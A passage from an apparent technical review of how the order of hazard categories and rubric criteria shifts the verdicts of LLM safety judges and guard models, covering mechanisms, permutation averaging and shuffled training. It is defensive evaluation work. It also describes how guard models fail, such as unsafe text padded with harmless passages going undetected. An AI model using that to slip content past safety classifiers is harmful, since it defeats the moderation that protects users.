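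Swapping the two answers changed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judges finished writing. Yet overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. A reading that always picks the first answer is still right in one of the two orders, and the judges may do little better than that on pairs they find difficult. Someone who measured only accuracy would therefore miss the problem, and measuring position bias would lead them to blame the judge for an effect of the reading method.

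Even when a judge began with a verdict, the reasoning that followed led to the opposite verdict on up to 5.5% of pairs. A moderation system that stops processing the output at "safe" would miss these reversals.

### Software that reorders the fields

The order of the output can also change unintentionally. Developers often ask for answers in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and use software that forces the model to follow that format. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (Cesista, 2024) reports that older versions of one such tool, Outlines, sorted the fields alphabetically. A form that listed "reasoning" before "answer" would therefore have made the model answer first. Cesista avoided this by naming the fields "1_reasoning" and "2_answer", which newer versions no longer require.

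Sorting like this could ruin an experiment on hazard categories. In the guitar list, for example, it would move Violence from first place to last. If researchers shuffled the categories in both the prompt and the form, the software would still make the judge answer in the same order every time. The researchers would think they had changed both orders, but only the order in the prompt would have changed. They could catch the problem by checking the order of the fields in the raw output.

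### One call for all items or one for each

Giving each item its own call prevents earlier answers from affecting later ones. But comparing separate calls with a joint call measures the effect of answering several items together, not the effect of their order.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with six fairly recent judges, including Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The judges checked whether research reports and records of coding agents at work met written criteria. On the coding records, every judge became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. On the research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions.

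The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports, and the relevant evidence was often scattered. Peng and colleagues think checking several criteria against such a long record spreads a judge's attention too thinly. Carryover could also contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra work.

The sizes of the losses are uncertain. The comparison used a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 29 coding criteria that the agent failed to meet, or roughly seven in each of four groups. The accuracy measure gives these failures as much weight as the far more numerous successes, so one extra mistake on them would lower the overall score by almost two points, and about six could produce a ten-point loss. But the loss is probably real for these records, because chance variation between runs was small and all six judges'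 scores fell.

Answering all the criteria together doesn't always cause such trouble. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Their main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper decision models were the same either way, though individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions.

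Zhang and colleagues come closest to linking joint answering with order. Giving their judges all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to mark a criterion as met, and this shift was much larger for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less.

They compared each criterion's answer in the joint call with its answer in a separate call, so the pattern can't come simply from easier criteria being near the top. But the criteria near the end of a rubric may be of a different kind, such as warnings about what an answer should leave out, and joint answering may affect these less wherever they appear. Shuffling each rubric before the joint call would show whether the smaller shift stays with the last positions or moves with the criteria.

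## Why are language models sensitive to order?

The best-supported cause is the models' architecture. Most language models process a prompt from left to right, so a category's place in the list determines which other text can influence how the model interprets it. Training also matters, because models with the same basic architecture favour different positions. A guard model might also memorise the order of the taxonomy it learned, but little direct evidence supports this. Whatever the cause, a small order effect changes a verdict only if the model was already close to undecided. The evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, logic puzzles and long documents, and none of it shows what causes order effects in hazard lists.

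### What each category can draw on

Most language models are transformers, networks that build up an internal representation of each token over dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's representation with information from other tokens. Causal attention uses only the token itself and earlier tokens, which suits a model that writes one token at a time.

For the four categories in the guitar example, the order of the list determines what each category can draw on:

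| Category | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | nothing earlier | Property crime, Privacy, Harassment |
| Harassment | Violence | Property crime, Privacy |
| Privacy | Violence, Harassment | Property crime |
| Property crime | Violence, Harassment, Privacy | nothing earlier |

Harassment and Privacy overlap. In the original order, the model can represent Privacy as covering only what Harassment doesn't, and in the reversed order it can represent Harassment as covering only what Privacy doesn't. The Llama Guard and Nemotron templates put the message after the list, so the model's representation of the message can depend on all four definitions, but its representations of the definitions can't depend on the message.

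In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured the effect of this restriction by moving whole blocks of a prompt. They gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions, with the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was hardly better than with no passage.

Experiments that change the models' internal processing support causal attention as the cause of order sensitivity. Ok and Lee copied the options' representations from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Stopping the options from drawing on the passage in the passage-first prompt cut accuracy to 42.5%. This is lower than with the passage last, where the options can't draw on it either, so the disruption to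 the model probably caused some of the drop.

Other architectures mostly fit this explanation too. The gap was only 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which lets all the tokens in a prompt draw on each other, and near zero for Dream, a diffusion model. It was 18.5 points for FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention but still processes text from left to right. BERT and similar models had no gap, but they seem to have been guessing, which would hide any effect of order.

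These experiments moved blocks rather than items in a list, but one result bears more closely on list order. Moving the passage to the end lowered the score by 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A, but by only 9.9 points when it was option D, the option nearest the passage. If hazard lists behave the same way, the last categories before the message would have an advantage.

### Why the first and last positions can have more influence

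Causal attention also gives early tokens more routes to the end of the prompt. The first category influences the last one both directly and through every category in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, with attention alone, the first token's influence grows with each layer until the other tokens have almost none.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's existing representation forward and add the new information to it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, describes the combination with a simple rule:

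new token i = (1 − α) × old token i + α × average of tokens 1 to i.

Suppose each of the four categories is a single token. The table shows how much each contributes to the representation of the last one.

| | Violence | Harassment | Privacy | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (α = 1), 1 layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Attention only (α = 1), 3 layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
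| With residuals (α = 0.5), 1 layer | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| With residuals (α = 0.5), 3 layers | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

In a model with residual connections and three layers, tokens at the start and end of the prompt have more influence than those in the middle. But in a real taxonomy prompt, the message and the output format come after the list of categories, so they would get most of the advantage of being last. Within the list, this simple rule would favour the earliest categories.

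Position encodings complicate the prediction. They tell the model how far apart tokens are, and often weaken attention to distant ones. For one simple kind of encoding, Wu and colleagues calculate that influence peaks at a distance of about

t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens,

where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the weakening. With m = 0.5, the peak is 37 tokens back in a model with 24 layers and 74 tokens back in one with 48. A longer message pushes the whole list further from the answer, so it could change which category benefits. RoPE, another common encoding, weakens distant tokens much more gradually.

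Measurements support the theory's predictions about influence. Chowdhury found the U-shaped pattern in an untrained Qwen2 model, with or without RoPE, and it remained after training. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) predicted the influence of each position in ten trained models. Their average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention relative to the residual connections in six models, influence moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

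Influence here means how much a small change to a token's representation would change the model's next word. It doesn't directly measure accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks to retrieve information, accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. So the architecture seems to create a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken.

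### "Lost in the middle" and newer models

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the U-shape well known. They placed the document that answered a question at different positions among many others. According to Chowdhury, GPT-3.5 and Claude did much worse when that document was in the middle.

The effect is smaller in many newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The test used 500 questions and five positions, so a two-point gap could be mostly chance. Further training on long texts can also reduce the effect, as *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports for Hunyuan-A13B.

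Harder tests still produce large drops in scores. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem among other unanswered problems. Four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored 16 to 56 points lower when the target problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. In five earlier models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, so the models had often solved the wrong problem.

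These inputs were at least 8,000 tokens long, while a list of 24 category names is perhaps 100 to 200 tokens. "Lost in the middle" is therefore weak evidence about short hazard lists. It is more relevant to long policies, where a judge could confuse a rule with a similar one nearby.

### Tests of the architectural explanation

Order can matter when rules depend on each other, as in logic puzzles. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models rules such as "if A, then B" and asked them to prove a conclusion. With 12 relevant rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 96.5% of puzzles when the rules followed the order of the proof, and on 76.0% to 84.5% in other orders. PaLM 2-L's success rate fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the rules were in reverse order.

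Causal attention can explain why models do best when the rules follow the order of the proof, since each rule can build on the ones before it. It doesn't explain the other order effects. GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules fully reversed (84.0%) than with a light shuffle (76.0%), while reversal was the worst order for PaLM 2-L. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the cause is left-to-right processing or patterns learned from the training text. Most hazard categories don't depend on each other, so these results are relevant mainly to policies with linked rules and exceptions.

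A model can also be sensitive to order without causal attention. Laya, whose labels changed so often in the sorting experiment, lets every token draw on every other, but its position encodings still mark where each option is. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tested Laya on 951 questions, and it changed its answer to 25.8% of them in at least one of several orders. When they retrained it so that every option started at the same position and could not draw on the others, the figure fell to 0.5%. Retraining on the same examples with the usual layout reduced it only to 7.2%.

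Causal attention does not guarantee a large order effect either. On three easier sets of questions, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters changed at most 2.4% of its answers, while the original Laya changed between 1.9% and 31.7%.

Diffusion models offer another test, because they can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, had models solve math problems with the answer written either before or after the reasoning. Putting the answer first reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by up to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, and by at most 14% for the diffusion model LLaDA.

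Dream lost up to 46%, although it is also a diffusion model. Its developers built it from a left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues think it retained some of that model's behavior. In Ok and Lee's experiment, however, moving the passage within the prompt barely affected Dream. A model may therefore be sensitive to the order of its output even when reordering its input has little effect. The mathematical problems also required reasoning, which many safety verdicts do not, so putting the verdict first may do less harm in moderation.

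Dream doesn't show the usual U-shape in long inputs either. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), Dream found the right document at every position in inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens. In longer inputs, it favoured documents near its response but not those near the start. This fits the theory that causal attention gives early text its advantage, but the test used only 30 samples per position.

### What models learn from ordinary lists

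People often put the most important or typical items first in a list, and write scales from low to high. A model trained on such text could learn to treat being first in a list as a sign of importance, or being last on a scale as a sign of severity.

Models can learn position biases from data. Wu and colleagues' small networks learned one when the right answer was always at one end. Examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy depended on whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. Adding five solved examples raised the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but slightly reduced it for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples' answers may have been unevenly spread over the letters.

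Differences between models also suggest that training contributes to order effects. The models tested on opinion surveys and rubrics all process text from left to right, yet some favoured early positions and others late ones, so causal attention alone can't determine the direction of the bias.

Ok and Lee argue that unfamiliar formats don't explain their result. Base and instruction-tuned models had nearly the same gap (14.7 and 14.1 points), and five examples of the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. But each instruction-tuned model shares its original training text with its base model, so comparing them can't rule out habits learned from that text. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shuffling may disrupt patterns GPT-4o is used to, but doesn't test this. The influence of writing conventions on how models apply hazard lists is still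 conjecture.

### Memorising the order of a taxonomy

A guard model trained with Privacy always listed as category 3 could learn to answer "3" whenever a message mentions someone's address, without using the list. If a deployer then moved Privacy to first place, the guard would still give the verdict "unsafe" and the category "3", but "3" would now refer to another category. This kind of memorisation should therefore cause more wrong category labels than wrong verdicts.

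When training Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers between examples to "avoid format memorization" and changed the expected answers to match. They didn't report results for a version trained without shuffling, so we don't know how much the shuffling helped.

In the closest test, Khan and L trained two copies of Laya on the same 2,818 examples, one with the options in a fixed order and the other with the order shuffled. Reordering the options after training changed 11.4% of the first copy's answers and 7.2% of the second's. But when they repeated the training with different random seeds, the ranges overlapped (8.6% to 13.8% for fixed order and 7.2% to 9.6% for shuffled order), and the averages differed by less than three points. Before this training, reordering changed 25.8% of Laya's answers. Even fixed-order training more than halved that rate, perhaps because the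 model learned to rely more on what the options meant.

DynaGuard-8B's developers built it to work with many policies, so memorising one taxonomy is also unlikely to explain why it lost accuracy when its rules were shuffled.

### Why borderline verdicts change most

Suppose a new order adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a judge calls a message unsafe. The same push has very different effects on different messages:

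| Probability of "unsafe" before | After | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | stays safe |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | changes to unsafe |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | stays unsafe |

An upward shift of about 0.4 in log-odds changes the verdict only for messages whose probability starts between about 0.40 and 0.50. Flipping a message that starts at 0.05 would take a shift of 2.9, more than seven times as large. Real shifts probably vary with the message and the category.

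Laya's answers fit this pattern. Khan and L divided the questions into thirds by the model's average confidence. Reordering changed 54% of the answers in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. Since some confident answers also changed, order must sometimes have a large effect.

A change inside a guard model can change its verdict by moving its score across the threshold. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded unsafe texts with harmless Wikipedia passages. As the input grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of unsafe texts that 15 guards caught fell from 73% to 23% on average. In the six guards they examined more closely, attention to the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the log-odds of "unsafe" fell with it. Artificially increasing attention to the unsafe text in selected parts of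 the network raised detection by up to 6.4 points, while doing so in random parts didn't help. The experiment changed the length of the judged text rather than the order of the categories, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not an order effect.

### How these causes compare with human ones

Limited effort is a leading explanation for people's preference for early options. Language models don't get tired or stop reading partway through a checklist, and they normally run every token through the same layers. Extra reasoning still reduces their order effects, much as extra care seems to in people. In Ok and Lee's experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut the gap between the two passage positions from 14.7 points to 7.5. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. Li and colleagues also found almost no position bias in models that reason at length before answering.

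Effort in people and written reasoning in models may have similar effects for different reasons. A person who makes more effort considers the later options more carefully. A model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt, so it can use both the options and the passage for each new word, even if it couldn't use the passage when it processed the options.

People who hear a long list may forget the early options, but a model's prompt stays available. Ok and Lee checked this by having models repeat the options. The models reproduced 94.7% of them exactly when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first. They still used the options badly when the passage came last, and answered far fewer questions correctly.

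Conversational norms might be a shared cause of order effects in people and language models. A model trained on human writing could learn the convention that a general question covers only what an earlier, specific one left out. This could explain some of the contrast effects that Armstrong found between models' answers, but the experiment didn't test for it.

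## Does averaging over several orders solve the problem, and what else helps?

Averaging a judge's answers over several orders makes its verdicts depend less on any one order, and three to five orders give most of the benefit. Averaging can't correct mistakes that the judge makes in every order, and it multiplies the number of calls. Asking about each category separately removes the list but usually takes even more calls. Telling a judge to ignore the order hardly helps. The evidence comes mainly from rubric scoring, ranking and multiple-choice tests. Nobody seems to have published a test of averaging on a hazard list, so its benefit there is an inference.

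### How permutation averaging works

Permutation averaging means running the same judgment under several orders and combining the results. For the guitar message, a moderation team would shuffle the four categories several times, put each shuffled list into an otherwise identical prompt, and record the judge's probability of "unsafe" each time. If the judge also answers for each category, the software has to match category numbers to names before combining the answers, because category 1 might be Violence in one prompt and Privacy in the next.

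Let s(π) be the probability of "unsafe" when the n categories are in order π. The full average is

m = (1 / n!) × Σ s(π),

where the sum covers all n! possible orders. Four categories have 24 orders. Someone who starts from a different version of the list still adds up the same 24 numbers, so m can't depend on the original order.

A list of 24 categories has too many possible orders to average over all of them, so a team has to sample K orders at random. The average over those K orders typically differs from m by about σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of the probability across orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many calls. If σ is 0.12, the typical error is 0.12 with one order, 0.06 with four and 0.03 with sixteen.

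Verdicts on borderline texts therefore still depend partly on which orders are drawn. Suppose the full average for a text is 0.55, σ is 0.12 and the cut-off is 0.5. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, a single random order gives the opposite verdict to the full average 34% of the time. An average of five orders does so 18% of the time, and an average of twenty 3% of the time.

In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the method for ranking. They had language models sort lists, for example by putting ten sums in order of value. They shuffled each list 20 times and chose the ranking whose pairwise order disagreed least with the 20 answers, a method they called permutation self-consistency. On the sums, Kendall's τ with the correct order rose from 0.835 to 0.896 for GPT-4 and from 0.347 to 0.529 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. The combined ranking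 also beat the best of the 20 individual runs, which is possible because different orders led to different mistakes. Raising the temperature instead of shuffling had little effect and sometimes made the results worse.

For multiple-choice questions with n options, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, averaged over rotations of the options instead of all possible orders, which reduced the calls per question from n! to n. Their method, PriDe, needs even fewer calls. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to its general bias toward that letter multiplied by the probability it gives the option's content. Over a full rotation every option gets every letter once, so if all the probabilities for each letter are multiplied together, the content factor is the same for every letter and the products differ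 only because of the bias. Zheng and colleagues estimate this bias on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and divide it out of the answer probabilities for the rest, which need only one call each.

Suppose the sample shows a bias of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and a judge then gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45. Dividing each probability by the bias for that option gives 0.92 and 1.13, or 0.45 and 0.55 after rescaling, so the answer changes from A to B. With 24 options and a 5% sample, PriDe averages 2.15 calls per text, compared with 24 for a full rotation. It doesn't need to be given the correct answers. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

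PriDe suits a prompt that asks for the single best-fitting category. It is less suited to a checklist with a yes or no for every category, because it assumes that the model's belief about each option doesn't depend on the order of the options, and carryover from one category to the next breaks that assumption. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

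### Combining the answers

The verdict can depend on how the answers are combined. Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.45 in four orders and 0.95 in two.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of at least 0.5 | 0.62 | unsafe |
| Most orders flag the text | 2 of 6 | safe |
| Any order flags the text | 2 of 6 | unsafe |
| Every order flags the text | 2 of 6 | safe |

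The average reflects the judge's confidence, while a majority vote treats 0.45 and 0.05 alike, so the average is better if the probabilities are informative. If the two high figures come from a quirk of two particular orders, the majority is safer. When a judge's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, the two rules give the same verdicts, because the average is almost the same as the share of orders that flag the text.

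Flagging a text if the judge flags it under any order can raise the false alarm rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts under each order, using six orders would wrongly flag between 2%, if the mistakes always fall on the same texts, and 11%, if they are independent. Flagging a text only if the judge flags it under every order can miss more harmful texts. A judge that catches 90% of harmful texts under each of six orders would catch only 53% this way if its misses are independent.

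A guard model released in May 2026 shows a similar trade-off when combining different tests rather than different orders. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compared using only the model's safe-or-unsafe answer with also calling a prompt unsafe if the model named any harm category or any trick for evading safeguards. The extra rules raised the F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, from 93.4 to 98.7 on a set of plainly dangerous requests. They lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where they caused more false alarms on ambiguous texts.

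For checklists, the result can also depend on whether the software averages before or after it applies the rule that one violated category makes a text unsafe. Suppose scores above 0.5 count as a "yes", and the judge gives Harassment 0.6 and Privacy 0.3 in half of the orders and the reverse in the other half. Every order then contains a "yes", so every verdict is "unsafe". But averaging each category first gives 0.45 for both, and the text passes as safe. Averaging the verdicts preserves the signal that the text may violate some rule, while averaging the categories gives a better idea of which rule to cite. A team that needs both can keep both averages, provided it decides beforehand which one determines whether a message is blocked.

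### How much averaging improves agreement with people

Xu and colleagues ran the most careful test, using their six rubric judges. For each text, they averaged ten scores, using either ten balanced orders of the score levels, ten random orders, or the usual order repeated ten times. They then compared the averages with human ratings of stories (HANNA) and news summaries (SummEval).

Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Their correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.015, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Balanced rotations are useful for measuring position bias, but random shuffles seem to be enough to reduce it.

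Averaging over orders beat repeating the usual order in 8 of the 12 combinations and was never significantly worse. The table shows the change in correlation and the spread of position effects from the logit model. A larger spread means a stronger bias.

| Judge | Spread of position effects | Change on HANNA | Change on SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | +0.070 | +0.027 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | −0.004 | +0.035 |
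| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | +0.076 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | −0.009 | +0.050 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | +0.021 | +0.018 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging improves agreement with people only when a judge is strongly biased to begin with. Across the six judges, however, bias and average gain are only weakly correlated (about 0.3). The least biased judge did gain little, but Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest bias and one of the smallest average gains.

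Reordering criteria is closer to reordering a hazard list, and in those results the size of the position shifts is even less closely linked to the gain from averaging. Averaging over criterion orders significantly improved agreement in 6 of 12 combinations. GPT-OSS-20B gained the most, with agreement rising from 0.201 to 0.290 on HANNA. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest shifts between positions but gained only about 0.02 on each dataset.

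One reason could be that correlation is unaffected by shifts that change every text's score equally, although such shifts can change the verdicts of a moderation system with a fixed cut-off. The share of correct verdicts is therefore a better test of averaging for hazard lists than correlation.

Averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did, and five gave about 85%. These results are close to the theoretical values. The variance due to order is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of orders averaged, so three orders should remove 74% of the variance that ten remove, and five should remove 89%. In Tang and colleagues' sorting tests, five orders gave 67% of the improvement from twenty.

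Repeating the usual order ten times recovered only 8% of the gain from averaging over different orders. Xu and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0, where ten repeats are nearly identical, so this comparison doesn't show that the other 92% came from removing bias. Some of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, since only averaging over different orders produced scores between whole numbers. A fairer control would repeat the usual order at a higher temperature. A moderation team that uses the judge's probability of "unsafe" already has fine-grained scores, so it may gain less from averaging.

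### What averaging leaves in place

Tang and colleagues proved that their combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, but the proof assumes that the errors in each answer are random. Averaging doesn't remove errors that are the same in every order. For example, a guard model that doesn't use its rules will make the same mistakes however the rules are ordered.

Averaging also reduces carryover without removing it. Suppose a judge gives Privacy a probability of 0.3 when it answers that category first and 0.6 after answering yes to Harassment. If Harassment comes first in half of the orders, the average for Privacy is 0.45. This average no longer depends on the order, but it differs from the probability the judge would have given Privacy alone.

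Averaging can also make a judge less accurate if the original order was good. DynaGuard-8B was less accurate when its rules were reordered, so an average over random orders would include many of its worse verdicts. The errors in those verdicts might partly cancel, as they did in the sorting tests, but Li and colleagues didn't combine the verdicts. When human labels show that one order is clearly better, using that order alone may be more accurate and take less compute.

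Averaging over several orders also takes more computation. On one Nvidia A100 chip, Li and colleagues measured 0.22 seconds per text for the guard model DynaGuard-4B and 9.7 seconds for a small general-purpose model that reasons first. At those speeds, a service with 10 million messages a day would need about 26 chips to run the guard model with one order and 128 with five. The reasoning model would need about 1,130 and 5,640. Real systems need fewer chips because they process messages in batches, but five orders still take roughly five times the work. Using the same five orders for every message reduces the work somewhat, because a server can store its processing of each list and reuse it, as long as the list comes before the message.

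Making the extra calls only for doubtful texts would save much more. If 15% of texts get a first probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and only those go through four more orders, the average is 1.6 calls per text instead of 5. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One saved reasoning in a similar way by training a guard model to write it out only for rules the model predicts to be hard. (This model and a different one by Feng and colleagues are both named AdaGuard.) Capital One's model wrote about 37% fewer tokens than when it reasoned about every rule, and its average F1 was slightly higher (90.3 vs. 89.7).

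Rerunning only the uncertain verdicts can miss order effects, because some confident answers also depend on order, as Khan and L found with Laya. Rerunning a random sample of confident verdicts under other orders would show whether a particular judge has the same problem.

### One category at a time

Asking about each category in its own call avoids both list-order effects and carryover. Inan and colleagues built this option into Llama Guard. The developer includes one category in the prompt and reads the probability that the first output token is "unsafe".

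With Nemotron's 24 categories, using a separate call for each category takes 24 calls per text, nearly five times as many as averaging over five orders, although each prompt is short. For a checklist with three or four categories, separate calls take about as many calls as averaging and remove the order effect completely. They may also improve accuracy on long material, as Peng and colleagues found with records of coding agents.

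Separate calls can change the judgment in other ways. A category defined as "any crime not covered elsewhere" makes no sense without the rest of the list. More categories also mean more chances for a false alarm, so each one may need a higher cut-off than a joint verdict. And a judge may flag a text for a harm outside the category in the prompt. When Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard on prompts one category at a time, its area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.69 for sexual content to 0.94 for drugs and other controlled substances, compared with 0.945 for the overall verdict. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the single-category prompts may not account for the whole gap.

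A compromise is to run the full list once and then ask separately about each category the judge flagged or found doubtful. For the guitar message, that would mean one call with the whole list and one each for Harassment, Privacy and Property crime. This still misses any category that the judge confidently but wrongly ruled out in the first call.

### Changing the prompt

A better prompt would be the easiest remedy. Xu and colleagues tried five changes to their basic prompt and measured the position effects that remained, with 1.00 meaning no improvement.

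| Change to the prompt | Bias compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|
| Describe the score levels in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
| Show the judge its own score from the usual order and ask for a new one | 0.94 |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Add worked reference points at both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

Telling the judge to ignore the order made practically no difference. Zheng and colleagues had a similar result when they told GPT-3.5-Turbo to consider shuffled options "fairly and without bias". They measured how much the model's success at finding the right answer varied with that answer's letter. With the instruction, this variation rose from 5.5 points to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge. A de-biasing prompt also backfired for the Collective Intelligence Project. Such an instruction can't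 change which parts of the prompt a model has processed before it reaches each option, so its failure isn't surprising.

Adding worked reference points was the only change that reduced the bias by a sizeable amount. In the logit model, a position one standard deviation better than average raised a score level's odds by 46% with the basic prompt and by 28% with the reference points. The bias remained significant in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Reference points may help because they give the judge something definite to compare a text with, so there are fewer near-ties in which position determines the score.

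The equivalent for a hazard list would be a pair of examples for each category, one that just violates it and one that falls just short. Inan and colleagues raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 0.847 to 0.872 by adding two to four examples per category. But nobody seems to have checked whether examples reduce order effects in hazard lists. Examples also make the prompt longer and have an order of their own. Zheng and colleagues found that solved examples could reduce a model's bias towards some letters while creating a bias towards others.

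### Training on shuffled lists

Developers can also train a guard model on lists in many different orders, so that an item's position doesn't predict the right answer. This requires no extra computation for each verdict. Several guard models are trained this way, but the evidence that it works is limited because developers rarely test the finished model for order effects.

Llama Guard's developers shuffled the category numbers during training in 2023, and Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled GLiGuard's labels at every training step, but neither group reported testing its model with the categories or labels reordered. *SingGuard* describes training data that vary which rules appear, how they are worded and whether they have numbers or letters, partly so that the model can't rely on a fixed order. The model's accuracy on changing policies was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for a general-purpose model,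 but that test changes the content of the rules, not just their order.

Li and colleagues went furthest with LPG, the guard model they built after finding order effects in others. For each training example, they drew a new list of 4 to 10 rules, always including any that the text violated, and shuffled it. In 30% of cases, they added one or two rules from another source.

They didn't repeat their own shuffling test on LPG. The closest evidence is a comparison between the original DynaBench test set and an altered version. In the altered version, they shuffled the rules for half of the examples. For 30% of the unsafe examples, they also deleted every violated rule and changed the correct answer to "safe". LPG's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%.

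This comparison can't isolate the effect of order. Accuracy for the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which had no such training, rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because it labels many texts safe and the altered version contains more safe texts. The deleted rules could likewise explain most of DynaGuard-4B's drop, since the larger DynaGuard model often kept the verdict "unsafe" after the violated rule was deleted. Sadhu and colleagues' later finding that LPG still locates the violated rule in a shuffled list is better evidence of robustness, although it concerns which rule the model cites more than its verdict.

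Two other results suggest that training can help. Averaging over orders barely improved RankVicuna, a model trained to rank search results, and made it slightly worse on two of four tests. Tang and colleagues think its training had already made it robust to position. Laya also became much less sensitive to order after ordinary training, and shuffling added little clear benefit. Training on the task may matter more than shuffling.

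### Making the verdict cite a rule

LPG and SingGuard both name the rule that a text violates. LPG's verdict, for example, takes the form "unsafe, policy 3". Li and colleagues argue that having to name a rule stops a model from making a vague judgment based on the text's tone. If so, the verdict should depend more on what the rules say and less on how they are arranged.

No experiment has tested this by comparing the same model with and without the citation. Li and colleagues removed several parts of LPG's training one at a time, but not the citation. Sadhu and colleagues found that LPG usually kept its "unsafe" verdict after they deleted the rule it had cited, which weakens the argument.

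Citations are still useful for checking a judge. A reviewer can delete the cited rule, run the judge again and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, another rule may also cover the text, or the cited rule may have had little effect on the verdict. Logs should record the rule's name as well as its number, because "policy 3" can refer to a different rule after each shuffle.

### Models that treat the list as a set

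Another approach changes the model so that the list has no order. Set-based prompting starts every category at the same position in the model's encoding and prevents categories from attending to each other. Attention adds up information from many tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two categories changes nothing except tiny rounding errors. A related method, PINE, lets categories attend to each other but arranges them by how strongly the model's attention links them, so their order in the prompt doesn't matter.

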